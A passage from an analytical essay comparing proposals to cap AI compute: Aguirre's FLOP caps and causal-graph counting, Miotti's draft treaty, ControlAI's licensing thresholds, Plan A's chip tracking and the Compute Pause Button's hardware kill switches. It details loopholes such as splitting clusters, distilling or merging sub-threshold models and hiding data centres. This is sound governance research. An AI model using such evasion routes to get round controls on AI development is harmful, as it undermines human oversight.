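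Aguirre may have raised the cap to let reasoning models work at human speed, but this is a guess, since he does not make the connection himself. His main text also gives a lower estimate, in which reasoning multiplies the required speed by hundreds or thousands. Starting from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, that gives between 10^17 and a few times 10^19 FLOP/s.

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is generous for models that reason less. It would allow about 25,000 copies of the original GPT-4 to work together, each at the pace of human thought. Meta's Llama 405B, a comparable but more efficient model, needs as little as 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s according to an NVIDIA figure Aguirre cites, so more than 300,000 copies would fit under the cap. Aguirre wants the caps to keep AI from becoming too fast as well as too powerful, but how fast a system can work at 10^20 FLOP/s depends on how efficiently it runs.

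### Which computation counts

Both caps require a way to decide which computation counts toward an output. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines a "compute causal graph" for each output, which contains every digital computation that could have changed the output by giving a different result. This includes the computation used to produce the output, train the model and prepare the training data. If another AI wrote some of that data, the computation behind that AI counts too. The graph goes no further back than the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

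From this he defines three quantities:

- Training Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of a trained neural network.
- Output Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of one output, including training.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between the two outputs.

Distillation means using a large model's answers to train a small one. Under these definitions, a developer cannot escape the cap by distilling an illegal model into a small one, because the small model's Training Compute includes the large model's. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one another 10^24, the small model's Training Compute is 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

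If people look at several trained models and discard all but one, Keep the Future Human does not count the computation spent on the discarded models. A company could train ten models at 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best and remain under the cap, even though its total computation was nine times the cap.

The definition of Inference Compute Rate determines whether a large data centre is legal. For example, a data centre with 200,000 H100s has a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twice the cap. Suppose its owner runs 10,000 copies of a chatbot, each on 20 chips and serving a different user. For simplicity, assume each copy runs at full speed and gives one answer per second, so an answer takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP.

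A single user receives each answer one second after the last, at a rate of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1/5,000 of the 10^20 FLOP/s cap. The other 9,999 copies do not count toward this rate because their computations cannot affect this user's answers.

But if all the data centre's answers belong to one series, each comes a ten-thousandth of a second after the last, and the rate is 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is illegal. Aguirre does not define a series, but he describes the cap as a limit on an AI system made of connected networks and other software. Copies that exchange no data are not connected in this sense, so the data centre is probably legal.

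*Keep the Future Human* says that, for a single network running steadily, the rate roughly equals the total speed of the cluster performing the inference. In this example, "the cluster" has to mean the 20 chips running one copy. If regulators instead counted every chip in the building, they would ban any sufficiently large cloud service.

Now suppose the owner gives all 10,000 copies a joint research project and lets them share their results. Any copy's work could change the final report, so all of their work enters the causal graph. The rate rises to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which exceeds the cap with no added chips. This fits Aguirre's purpose, since he asks readers to picture superintelligence as, at a minimum, many AGIs that run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

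An inspector could not tell the chatbot service from the research project by counting chips. Aguirre partly addresses this by presuming that earlier computations affect later ones wherever a physical path exists, unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. The owner would have to show that the copies were independent, and the inspector would need evidence about software and network traffic. MIRI's chip limit avoids this difficulty, but it also puts harmless data centres under monitoring.

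The definitions may also limit how long a system can work on its own. Aguirre's chapter applies the 10^27 FLOP cap to all the computation that goes into an output, including training and running the model. A system that ran at 10^20 FLOP/s and kept building on its own earlier work would reach the cap in 116 days if its training had taken no computation, or in 58 days if training had used half the cap.

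A person could prevent this by significantly changing the system's input, which would remove the earlier AI work from the count. This rewards companies for keeping people involved, which suits a plan for tool AI, but Aguirre does not say how large a change must be to qualify as significant, and a company might pay people to make trivial edits. He also states the cap differently in his table of safety standards, where the 10^27 limit covers only training, so an uninterrupted run would face no such deadline.

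### Enforcing a cluster size through the chips

A company might link more chips than it reports, so Aguirre would build some of the enforcement into the hardware. In one method he describes in Keep the Future Human, each chip stores an allow-list of other chips and connects only to those. Each chip also holds a secret cryptographic key and proves its identity by signing messages with it.

To keep clusters below 10^18 FLOP/s, the governor (by default the company that sells the chips) could divide H100s into groups of 1,000 and give each chip a list of the other 999 in its group. A buyer of 10,000 H100s could house them in one building but would have ten separate clusters. Without fast links between them, the clusters could not easily train one large model together.

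This works only if the groups are closed. Limiting the number of names on each list would not cap cluster size, because chips that each connect to only two others can still form a ring of any length. Aguirre mentions an alternative in which the governor approves each connection between a pair of chips. That would avoid the problem if the governor kept a map of the whole network and refused any link that made a cluster too large.

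Aguirre suggests that allow-lists could also enforce a limit on inference speed. They would work well for a single large model whose parts must constantly exchange data. A closed group of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just under the cap of 10^20, so no model confined to it could exceed the cap.

They would work less well for the research project described above. The owner could put 5,000 copies in each of two closed groups and pass findings between them as text. Text needs little bandwidth and could travel through ordinary computers, which have no allow-lists. Together, the two groups would exceed the cap under Aguirre's definitions, but the chips would not prevent it.

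Catching this would require other tools. Aguirre proposes metering, in which the governor licenses a limited amount of computation and the chips stop when it runs out. He also wants chips to produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation used in a training run. With metering, the governor would at least know how much computation each group had used, though not whether the groups had worked together.

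Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of the controls, and that manufacturers could activate these features through software updates. More robust controls would require later generations of hardware. He cites as precedents Apple, which can remotely lock a stolen device, and IBM and Intel, which sell processing capacity that they unlock on demand. These examples show that the basic mechanism works at scale, but they are weaker evidence that it would withstand tampering by a government with its own chip laboratories and years to study the hardware.

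### Dangerous systems below the caps

Aguirre thinks the caps can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but he calls a computation limit a "somewhat blunt tool" against AGI. He acknowledges that even a perfectly enforced limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society or create acute risks, unless the limit is quite low.

In *Engineering the future*, Keep the Future Human argues that tool AI is probably manageable, at least while it remains about as powerful as the most advanced systems of the day. But the paper's caps allow at least ten times the training computation of the leading models it lists, so they would not by themselves keep AI at that level.

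*Keep the Future Human* therefore adds liability and safety rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for a system would share liability for the harm it caused. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

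Aguirre hopes that most companies would respond by not building full AGI until they could make it trustworthy. Liability would also be quicker to put in place than regulation, because legislators could clarify it before anyone had written detailed technical standards. By his count, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law.

But the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Executives who believe their system is safe may not be deterred. Aguirre concludes that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale harm, and wants regulators to approve the most capable systems in advance.

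Aguirre presents his package as a ban on full AGI as well as superintelligence, but his safety standards would let a developer train an AGI below the caps if a national authority first approved its safety and security plan. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, protection would therefore depend on officials judging how dangerous the system would be before it existed. Scher and colleagues think nobody can do this reliably.

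The liability rules also have a gap. Besides exempting weak or narrow systems, Keep the Future Human exempts models that use little computation, however capable they are. The threshold would be at most a tenth of the caps, or 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s, and a developer could claim the exemption by submitting credible estimates of both figures. If better methods made AGI possible with 10^26 FLOP, its developer could avoid strict liability. The approval rules would still apply because they depend on what a system can do, and regulators could set the exemption lower from the start.

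The most direct remedy would be a lower cap. Aguirre's plan allows for this, since an international agency could reduce the limits as algorithms improve. His defence of tool AI also weakens the case for starting as high as 10^27. He argues that the industry would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware to train and run smaller models, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those that generate images or make scientific predictions, use far less computation than the caps permit. Much of this would still hold at a cap of 10^26.

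Aguirre's reasons for not going further appear to be at least partly political. He says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, a plan with categorical bans that would channel all frontier AI development through one international body, but he expects it to need even more political will and coordination than his own plan.

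## A Narrow Path and the 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap

*A Narrow Path*, the other plan that Aguirre says he would endorse, comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the security risks of advanced AI. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, presented the plan in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. In 2023, while at the AI company Conjecture, he had written a draft treaty that would cap the computation used for any AI system but set no limit on chips. By March 2025, ControlAI wanted governments to license training runs and also data centres with a computing speed equal to about 100 H100s or more.

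### The treaty's two thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. A lower Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements and outside audits.

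Miotti does not derive either number. He says only that the computation needed to develop a system is an imperfect proxy for its capabilities. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as the Moratorium Threshold allows. The cap was therefore well below the frontier, as it was when MIRI chose the same 10^24 FLOP two years later.

MIRI would let people keep using existing models. Miotti's treaty is stricter, because it also requires states to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the threshold, with no exception for older ones. Read literally, it would have required OpenAI to withdraw and delete GPT-4 if the United States had joined. Such a rule would be even harder to apply now that many models above the threshold are open-weight.

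The treaty's unit is also a problem, because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs at 16 or 8 bits. On a strict reading, that arithmetic doesn't count towards either threshold. A regulator could instead convert by bit length, as MIRI's hardware unit does, so that 10^24 operations at 32 bits would equal 4 × 10^24 at 8 bits. With that conversion, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 8 bits, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, would be legal under Miotti's cap and illegal under MIRI's, although both caps are 10^24.

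The treaty also bans human-level AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, however little computation they need. This ban would cover an AGI built with less than 10^24 FLOP, which the cap alone would allow. But the treaty defines AGI as AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and it doesn't specify how wide the variety must be or include a test. States would probably rely on the FLOP figures, which they can at least estimate.

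Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them, and an international agency would adjust them. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the treaty only commits states to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency. Until it exists, the yearly conference can discuss the thresholds, but the treaty has no voting rule for changing them.

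### What counts as advanced hardware

The treaty would let anyone build a cluster of any size. Its main hardware rule would require states to report the amount and locations of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. Advanced hardware means powerful chips "that can be used to build artificial intelligence systems above the Danger Threshold".

The Danger Threshold is so low that almost any modern AI chip fits that description. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, a single H100 reaches 10^21 FLOP in 29 days. By MIRI's estimate of their capacity, most consumer PCs would take three to ten months. Slower chips could also qualify, because people can use many of them together.

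The treaty does not define how large a concentration of chips must be before states have to report it. A training run on as few as 100 H100s could reach the Moratorium Threshold in ten months, though "large" suggests thousands of chips. To make a secret run take at least four years, states would have to report every cluster of more than about 20 H100s, which is close to the limit MIRI later chose.

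A state could also cheat easily by leaving a data centre off its list of declared sites. The draft treaty requires a reporting procedure that lets authorities verify declared sites and detect secret ones, but Miotti leaves the rules for independent inspections to later negotiations.

States must also test emergency plans for halting dangerous development, for instance by stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold. Officials would have a month to notice a run on 1,000 H100s and intervene, but only seven hours if the run used 100,000. A cluster threshold would help because officials would already know which machines to watch.

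### Three phases and a 20-year pause

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in 2024, covers much more than a cap on computation. Its subject is how to respond to the risk of extinction in a way that would work for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, without one country imposing its will on the rest.

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of uncontrollable AI. These measures include licences for models above a certain size. ControlAI says that if governments carry out this phase correctly, it should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the controls survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers to evade them. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers work out how to measure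 intelligence and how to engineer powerful AI that stays under human control.

Phase 1 also includes an international AI project called GUARD. The idea of giving a single body special permission goes back to the debate over Miotti's treaty. In 2023 he and two co-authors had proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, exempt from a global cap. The treaty does not mention the consortium, and one reader of the draft welcomed the omission. The reader argued that if a cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will demand exceptions for their own vital projects, and that if it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, it is dangerous for the consortium too.

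That is a fair objection to any plan that puts frontier development in one place. A single project would at least have no competitors, so it could stop when its results looked worrying, and its staff would have less reason to cut corners on security. These advantages reduce the risk, but they don't give the researchers a way to control a superintelligence if they build one.

### The figures in ControlAI's licensing scheme

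ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, sent to the US government on 14 March 2025, proposes a national licensing scheme with numerical thresholds. Developers would need a training licence for any model above "10^25 FLOP". Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above "10^17 FLOP/s". A further licence, with no threshold, would cover applications that use a licensed model.

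National licensing belongs to Phase 0, and both figures in the submission apply to a single American regulator. For the international stage, ControlAI suggests a deal in which countries such as the UK, France and China accept American standards and impose equivalent rules on their own companies, but it gives no separate figures.

The table compares the scheme with the treaty of 2023.

| | Miotti's draft treaty, 2023 | ControlAI's licensing scheme, 2025 |
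|---|---|---|
| Who applies the rules | Every state that joins | A national regulator |
| Lower training threshold | 10^21 FLOP, safeguards required | None |
| Higher training threshold | 10^24 FLOP, banned | 10^25 FLOP, licence required |
| Hardware | States report "large concentrations" | Licence required above 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Banned at any size | Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence | Superintelligence and certain dangerous capabilities |

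The training threshold is ten times higher, and crossing it is no longer illegal. A licensed company could train a model of any size if the regulator accepted its risk management plan and the model broke none of the bans on capabilities. These changes may reflect the different purposes of a global treaty and a proposal for American law, rather than Miotti coming to think larger models were safe. ControlAI was writing for an administration that wanted the country to lead in AI.

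The capability bans also start at different levels. Miotti's treaty prohibits human-level AI, while under ControlAI's scheme AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". An AI that only matched human intelligence would apparently be eligible for a licence under ControlAI's scheme. This is odd, because the same submission compares building AGI to building the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Other rules might stop such an AI, since developers would need a robust safety case showing that it was predictable and controllable, and ControlAI believes nobody currently knows how to show that for AGI.

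ControlAI used the same two thresholds in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for American policymakers, and in a British brief with the same title. In all three documents, a board would define the thresholds, so 10^25 and 10^17 are best read as starting values. None gives a chip count or explains how ControlAI arrived at either number.

A later essay by Leahy and Alfour, *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, sets out ControlAI's position soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026. It does not repeat or replace the two figures. It mentions export controls on countries that build data centres "above a certain level", but does not specify the level.

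### What the compute licence would cover

At dense FP16, 10^17 FLOP/s equals about 101 H100s. This is roughly six times MIRI's limit and a tenth of the speed at which *Keep the Future Human* requires stronger verification of clusters. The threshold in the 2023 American order was a thousand times higher. An owner could run twelve eight-chip H100 servers without a licence, but would need one for thirteen servers or a single GB200 NVL72 rack.

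ControlAI does not say which precision to use. At dense FP8, the threshold falls to about 51 H100s. It is also unclear whether "operating above" 10^17 FLOP/s refers to a data centre's peak speed or its actual speed. At 40 percent utilisation, a data centre would need about 250 H100s to perform 10^17 useful operations a second. Peak speed would be simpler to measure, because an inspector could calculate it from a list of chips, whereas actual speed changes from hour to hour.

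The scheme is also vague about hardware. The rule covers cloud providers as well as data centres, so a cloud company presumably can't avoid it by spreading its chips over many small sites. But a developer that owns its hardware could perhaps avoid it by putting 90 H100s in each of ten buildings and connecting them over a network. ControlAI's documents include no tests like MIRI's for when separate machines count as one cluster.

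Even with these gaps, the two thresholds fit together reasonably well. Dividing one by the other gives the time an unlicensed data centre would need to reach the level of a licensed training run:

10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

That assumes the chips run at full speed. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would take about eight years. Finishing it in a month would require about a hundred times as much hardware as the licensing threshold for data centres, so the regulator would already know about the machines behind almost any commercial run above 10^25 FLOP.

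By the same arithmetic, a data centre just below the licensing threshold, running at 40 percent utilisation, would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP over the 20 years of Phase 0. That is slightly more than Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. If training methods stood still and owners didn't combine their hardware, nobody could use a single unlicensed data centre to train a model much larger than the leading one of 2023. This calculation, which ControlAI does not make, suggests that 10^17 FLOP/s is low enough to be useful for a 20-year pause under those conditions.

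The training threshold is harder to connect with the aim of preventing superintelligence. The introduction to *A Narrow Path* puts the cost of creating superintelligence at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. By MIRI's estimate of training costs, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly ten million dollars, less than a thousandth of the lowest figure in that range. This comparison may overstate the margin of safety, because the introduction's figure probably covers research and data centres as well as a single run. One reader who checked the introduction's claims found no source for that figure.

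The threshold is less cautious if the danger comes from models close to the present frontier. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were near the frontier in 2025, each took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. Miotti's treaty would probably have banned both, but under ControlAI's scheme their developers would not have needed a training licence. They would have needed a compute licence for the data centres, or would have rented chips from a company that had one. The licence holder would have had to track its hardware and know its customers. The regulator would therefore have known who was using the chips, but not necessarily how good the resulting model was.

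### Better algorithms on the same hardware

A commenter on the announcement of *A Narrow Path* thought its main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not easily block improvements in algorithms. Researchers can look for better training methods on small clusters, or just by thinking. If they find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, an unlicensed data centre that can perform 10^24 FLOP in ten months could train a model that previously required 10^25. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, this tenfold reduction would take about two years.

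The plan does restrict one source of algorithmic progress. Under the heading "No AIs improving AIs", it would stop developers from using AI systems to build better ones. This could make a large difference if AI takes over most AI research, since automated researchers might find new methods much faster than people do. The rule would not restrict improvements that human researchers find themselves.

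Other readers objected to this rule for the opposite reason. One thought it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful, and preferred a plan that imposed fewer burdens and reacted to dangers as they appeared. The reply was that the rule covers only "found systems", AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write as code, so most ordinary software would be unaffected.

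The same reader asked whether ChatGPT was a found system, since its developers use an optimisation method, gradient descent, to set the numbers that determine its behaviour. It seems to be one under the authors' definition, as does nearly every other useful recent AI system. The rule would therefore leave word processors and web browsers alone but could restrict a company that uses a chatbot to help design the next model. This is probably intentional, since the plan aims to stop superintelligence, but it means the rule would restrict much more than the authors' reply suggests.

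ControlAI has since made much of the same case about algorithms itself, though against a different policy. Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States partly because companies could spend the money on better algorithms instead. They point out that existing data centres could then run increasingly powerful models, possibly including superintelligence.

Their evidence is an example from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. He says that training GPT-2, an early language model, originally cost perhaps $43,000 and that training an equivalent model today costs about $73. Leahy and Alfour call this a more than five-hundredfold gain in efficiency. But the drop also reflects cheaper and faster hardware, so it overstates what algorithms contributed. GPT-2 is also a small model that many people have worked to reproduce cheaply, so costs may fall more slowly for frontier models.

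Still, the argument also applies to ControlAI's own thresholds. If better algorithms can make existing data centres dangerous, they can do the same to data centres below 10^17 FLOP/s. Leahy and Alfour respond by putting the ban on superintelligence first and treating computing power as one of several "precursors" that governments should regulate and monitor. This is sensible, because a ban on superintelligence doesn't become weaker when training needs less computing power. But inspectors still have to detect violations, and they can't see that a model is about to become superintelligent as directly as they can see a building full of chips.

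ControlAI's licensing scheme deals with the problem mainly by letting the board that sets the thresholds lower them as methods improve. To keep up with a threefold yearly improvement, the board would have to cut both thresholds by about two-thirds each year. After two years of such cuts, the compute licence would start at about 11 H100s, fewer than MIRI allows, and the regulator would have many more data centres to license. MIRI tries to avoid this by directly restricting research into better methods, a far more intrusive policy that ControlAI's three licensing documents do not propose.

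### Whether the regulators would be independent

*A Narrow Path* relies heavily on national regulators. They would have "adequate independence from political decision-making" and powers that include shutting down projects, permanently revoking licences and, in extreme cases, dissolving companies and auctioning their assets.

A red-team exercise in 2025 tested these assumptions against China's political system. ControlAI helped host it, and one of its staff, David Kasten, commented on the resulting analysis before publication. According to the analysis, a Chinese regulator could not be independent in this way because it would face pressure from the central government, local officials and the companies themselves. It might start by tolerating a slightly under-reported training run and eventually ignore an attempt to build superintelligence.

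Its evidence comes mostly from other industries. Between 2013 and 2017, for example, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories from a national campaign against air pollution. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local officials could protect data centres in the same way, since they value the investment and prestige data centres bring. A compute licence would be particularly vulnerable to this because someone has to check the hardware and customer records at each site.

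The analysis also describes how a company might get around the training threshold by using grey-market chips to train several models that each stay below the limit, then merging them into a more capable one. It is uncertain how well a merged model would perform compared with one from a single large run. But ControlAI's licensing documents do not specify whether the regulator should add the models' computation together, as Aguirre's counting method would.

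These examples show only that enforcement in China can fail. The analysis also includes a counterexample, China's civil nuclear industry, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. Those bodies aren't politically independent, yet the author considers the industry well regulated. The proposed remedy is to require competence, transparency and outside verification instead of independence.

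That would be a useful change in other countries too. Under ControlAI's American proposal, the president would nominate the regulator's commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with staggered terms and a near-equal balance between the parties. This would give them some protection from political pressure. But ControlAI also suggests funding the regulator with fees from the companies it regulates, which could make it reluctant to shut them down. In Britain the regulator would be independent but under a government department.

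Another criticism is that *A Narrow Path* doesn't address the danger of a state abandoning the agreement until Phase 1. The red-team analysis says this danger exists from the start. China has a reason to cooperate while it depends on foreign chips, but that reason weakens as it learns to make its own. The analysis therefore recommends early incentives, such as access to advanced chips and the best safety-tested models, along with sanctions for states that break the rules.

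The proposals in Leahy and Alfour's essay address some of the criticisms in this analysis, though the essay is not a reply to it. They want agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to restrain itself alone. Miotti's treaty, by contrast, would have come into force 60 days after a second state ratified it. Leahy and Alfour also want countries to inspect one another, with export controls or sanctions for violators. A Chinese regulator's independence would matter less if foreign inspectors could check its work.

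Mutual inspection still requires a clear threshold, because inspectors from one country can't demand access to a data centre in another unless the agreement specifies which data centres they may visit. ControlAI's 10^17 FLOP/s would be a starting point, but negotiators would first have to agree on the numerical precision, whether to measure peak or actual speed, and how to treat separate buildings that work on the same computing job.

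## Plan A and the Compute Pause Button: tracking chips through the supply chain

Owners can try to stay below a cluster threshold by splitting up their hardware. Two plans try to prevent this by tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Plan A, from a non-profit called the AI Futures Project that forecasts AI development, would have the United States and China slow AI progress together. The Compute Pause Button, from a group of mostly independent researchers, is a set of tools for stopping large training runs.

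Neither plan gives a chip-count threshold comparable to MIRI's 16. The fullest public summary of Plan A's chip rules mentions no minimum cluster size, and the Compute Pause Button only cites thresholds from other proposals. The most important threshold in both plans is the performance level at which a chip counts as an AI chip.

### A slowdown until 2040

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan A as a story about what governments should do, rather than as a forecast. In the story, the US and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

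Plan A is a managed slowdown rather than an indefinite halt. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that companies in several countries scale "slowly and safely together towards superintelligence". Axios' *First look* quotes the plan's authors using the phrase "verified slowdown". Semafor calls the plan a temporary pause, which is a little misleading because companies would keep building more capable models for much of the decade.

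The authors also sketch a stricter option, Plan S, which would try to delay superintelligence for longer. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one author told a reader that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

### From the factory to the data centre

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports the plan, lists its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

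- Factories that make AI chips must register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers, such as Google, must do the same, and need further permission to resell chips.
- Data centres that house the chips must register and pass inspections, which include a demanding test of their security against cyberattack.
- Data centres that train AI must also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they are running.

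With records from all three groups, inspectors can find how many chips are missing by comparing the number that factories made with the number that data centres hold. Even a small percentage could matter. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of a million H100s and one group had collected the other 10,000, that group could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in ten months.

Eventually the chips would also run cryptographic software that lets either the US or China halt their work at any time. Neither government would have to trust the other to stop, because each could stop the other's data centres itself. Either government could also do this during an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade, though the other could retaliate in the same way.

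Alexander says this software might not be ready in time, in which case governments would start with cruder kill switches. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) makes a similar point about tools for checking what chips are doing. He thinks a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his conclusion fits the timelines for hardware controls given below.

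Under the deal, a consortium would also set the same compute ceiling for every company. Governments would gradually let AI capabilities rise as they became more confident. Smaller powers would receive a share of the world's compute in return for joining. Plan A predicts that, if all this happened, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading company by 2035.

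Alexander gives no figure for the ceiling, in FLOP or in chips, and it is unclear who would decide to raise it. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A details how to make computation visible to governments but includes no decision procedures. This is a serious gap because the ceiling does the job of the training caps in the other plans, and inspectors could know the location of every chip without knowing whether a proposed training run was legal.

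Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, has since suggested a first step that companies could take without a treaty. His *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) proposes that they regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He points out that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. Audited reports would make that harder for a known company, but auditors would still need something like Plan A's chip records to find hardware that a company had never declared.

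### Phones, laptops and the 5 to 10 percent estimate

Controls on AI chips would achieve little if someone could train a frontier model on ordinary devices. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that this would require linking about 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. He thinks the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many, but not in secret.

On raw speed alone, the estimate looks much too high. About 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs of 2025, in five months at 40 percent utilisation. By MIRI's estimate, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so 100,000 of them equal at most a million PCs, while five percent of the world's phones and computers is well over a hundred million devices.

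Plan A may assume larger future models, and phones are slower than PCs. But most of the gap probably exists because scattered devices work together poorly. Alexander says slow connections and small memories make each device far less useful than its speed suggests. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips in different places.

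The estimate therefore depends on distributed training staying inefficient. If better software let home devices do ten times as much useful work, the share would fall to between 0.5 and 1 percent. It would also be lower if the dangerous model were smaller than frontier models.

Economic growth could also weaken this protection, since a given number of devices would be easier to gather discreetly if factories made far more of them. Plan A suggests acting if production of consumer hardware seems on track to reach about twice current levels. Governments could cap total production and let companies trade permits (cap-and-trade), require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that people can't use them to train AI, or do both by capping only the old kind of chip.

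At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s, according to Alexander, though an economic boom driven by AI could bring this forward. Doubling the number of devices would cut the share needed for a frontier model only to between 2.5 and 5 percent, still far too many devices to collect unnoticed. The trigger is therefore cautious and leaves some room for error in the original estimate.

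People wouldn't need a licence for a laptop under these rules, but they might pay more for one until manufacturers redesigned their chips. That redesign is uncertain, since Alexander doesn't explain how a chip could run games and AI models well but be useless for training.

### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to pause all training above a certain amount of computation. They don't choose the amount, and mention 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run only as examples of figures that regulatory proposals often cite. An expert panel would revise the limits regularly, and could lower them when a new model matched the previous best performance with less computation.

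The plan combines controls inside the chips, records of where chips go, and legal limits on making and selling them. The table lists the controls inside or around the chips, with the 2025 estimates of how long each would take to develop.

| Control | How it works | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap | The hardware counts operations and stops at a limit | Several years | Developers can split a run into smaller ones |
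| Offline licensing | A chip stops when it has used up its licensed computation | Within a year, using firmware | Skilled users may forge licences or tamper with the firmware |
| Fixed sets | Chips can connect only to a limited number of others, or only slowly | Less than a year | Developers can train across separate sets |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a trained model until an authority releases the key | One to five years | The original developer can still misuse the model |

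In the most secure version of a FLOP cap, a tamper-proof box would hold the AI chip and a small second processor that monitors everything the chip does. When the chip passes an intermediate result to another chip, the second processor would attach a receipt recording the computation used to produce it. Adding up the receipts, starting from the random numbers that training began with, would give the total computation used to produce the finished model. This total would be close to what Aguirre calls Training Compute. But the boxes don't exist yet, and every party to an agreement would have to trust their design.

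Offline licensing is simpler and works much like the metering that Aguirre proposes. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can deliver each new licence on a physical device. To pause AI development, the authority would stop renewing licences.

The licences alone would not enforce a training cap. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so a monthly licence would have to allow about that much. A company with 10,000 licensed H100s could then perform 10^25 FLOP in a month without any chip exceeding its licence. The authority would have to check how many licences each company held and whether its chips worked together, so it would again have to define a cluster.

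Limits on interconnection are supposed to help with this. Regulators could require data centres to use slow cables, keep groups of chips physically apart, or have manufacturers build connection limits into the chips, as Aguirre proposes. Al Ramiah and colleagues are less confident in such limits than he is, citing DeepMind research in which training across separate locations needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models. They conclude that regulators should use connection limits only alongside tools that track total computation.

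The plan would also record each AI chip's serial number, owner, location and declared purpose from manufacture onward. Inspectors would compare these records with factory logs and customs documents. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of customers who wanted large amounts of compute. To stop anyone building a secret chip factory, regulators would monitor the machines and materials needed for one, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography systems (which print the smallest features on advanced chips).

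The most drastic measure is a quota on production. Governments would agree how many high-performance chips each country could make, and manufacturers would need a licence to produce more than a set amount. Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow the idea from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate demand. They don't suggest how many chips the quota should allow.

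Nobody can evade a quota by splitting up a cluster, which is an advantage over every threshold considered so far. But a quota works slowly because it doesn't affect chips companies already own, and it raises prices for harmless users as well as dangerous ones. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* would still prefer a version of Plan A built around heavy restrictions on the supply of compute. He guesses that this could provide 15 to 30 more years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving.

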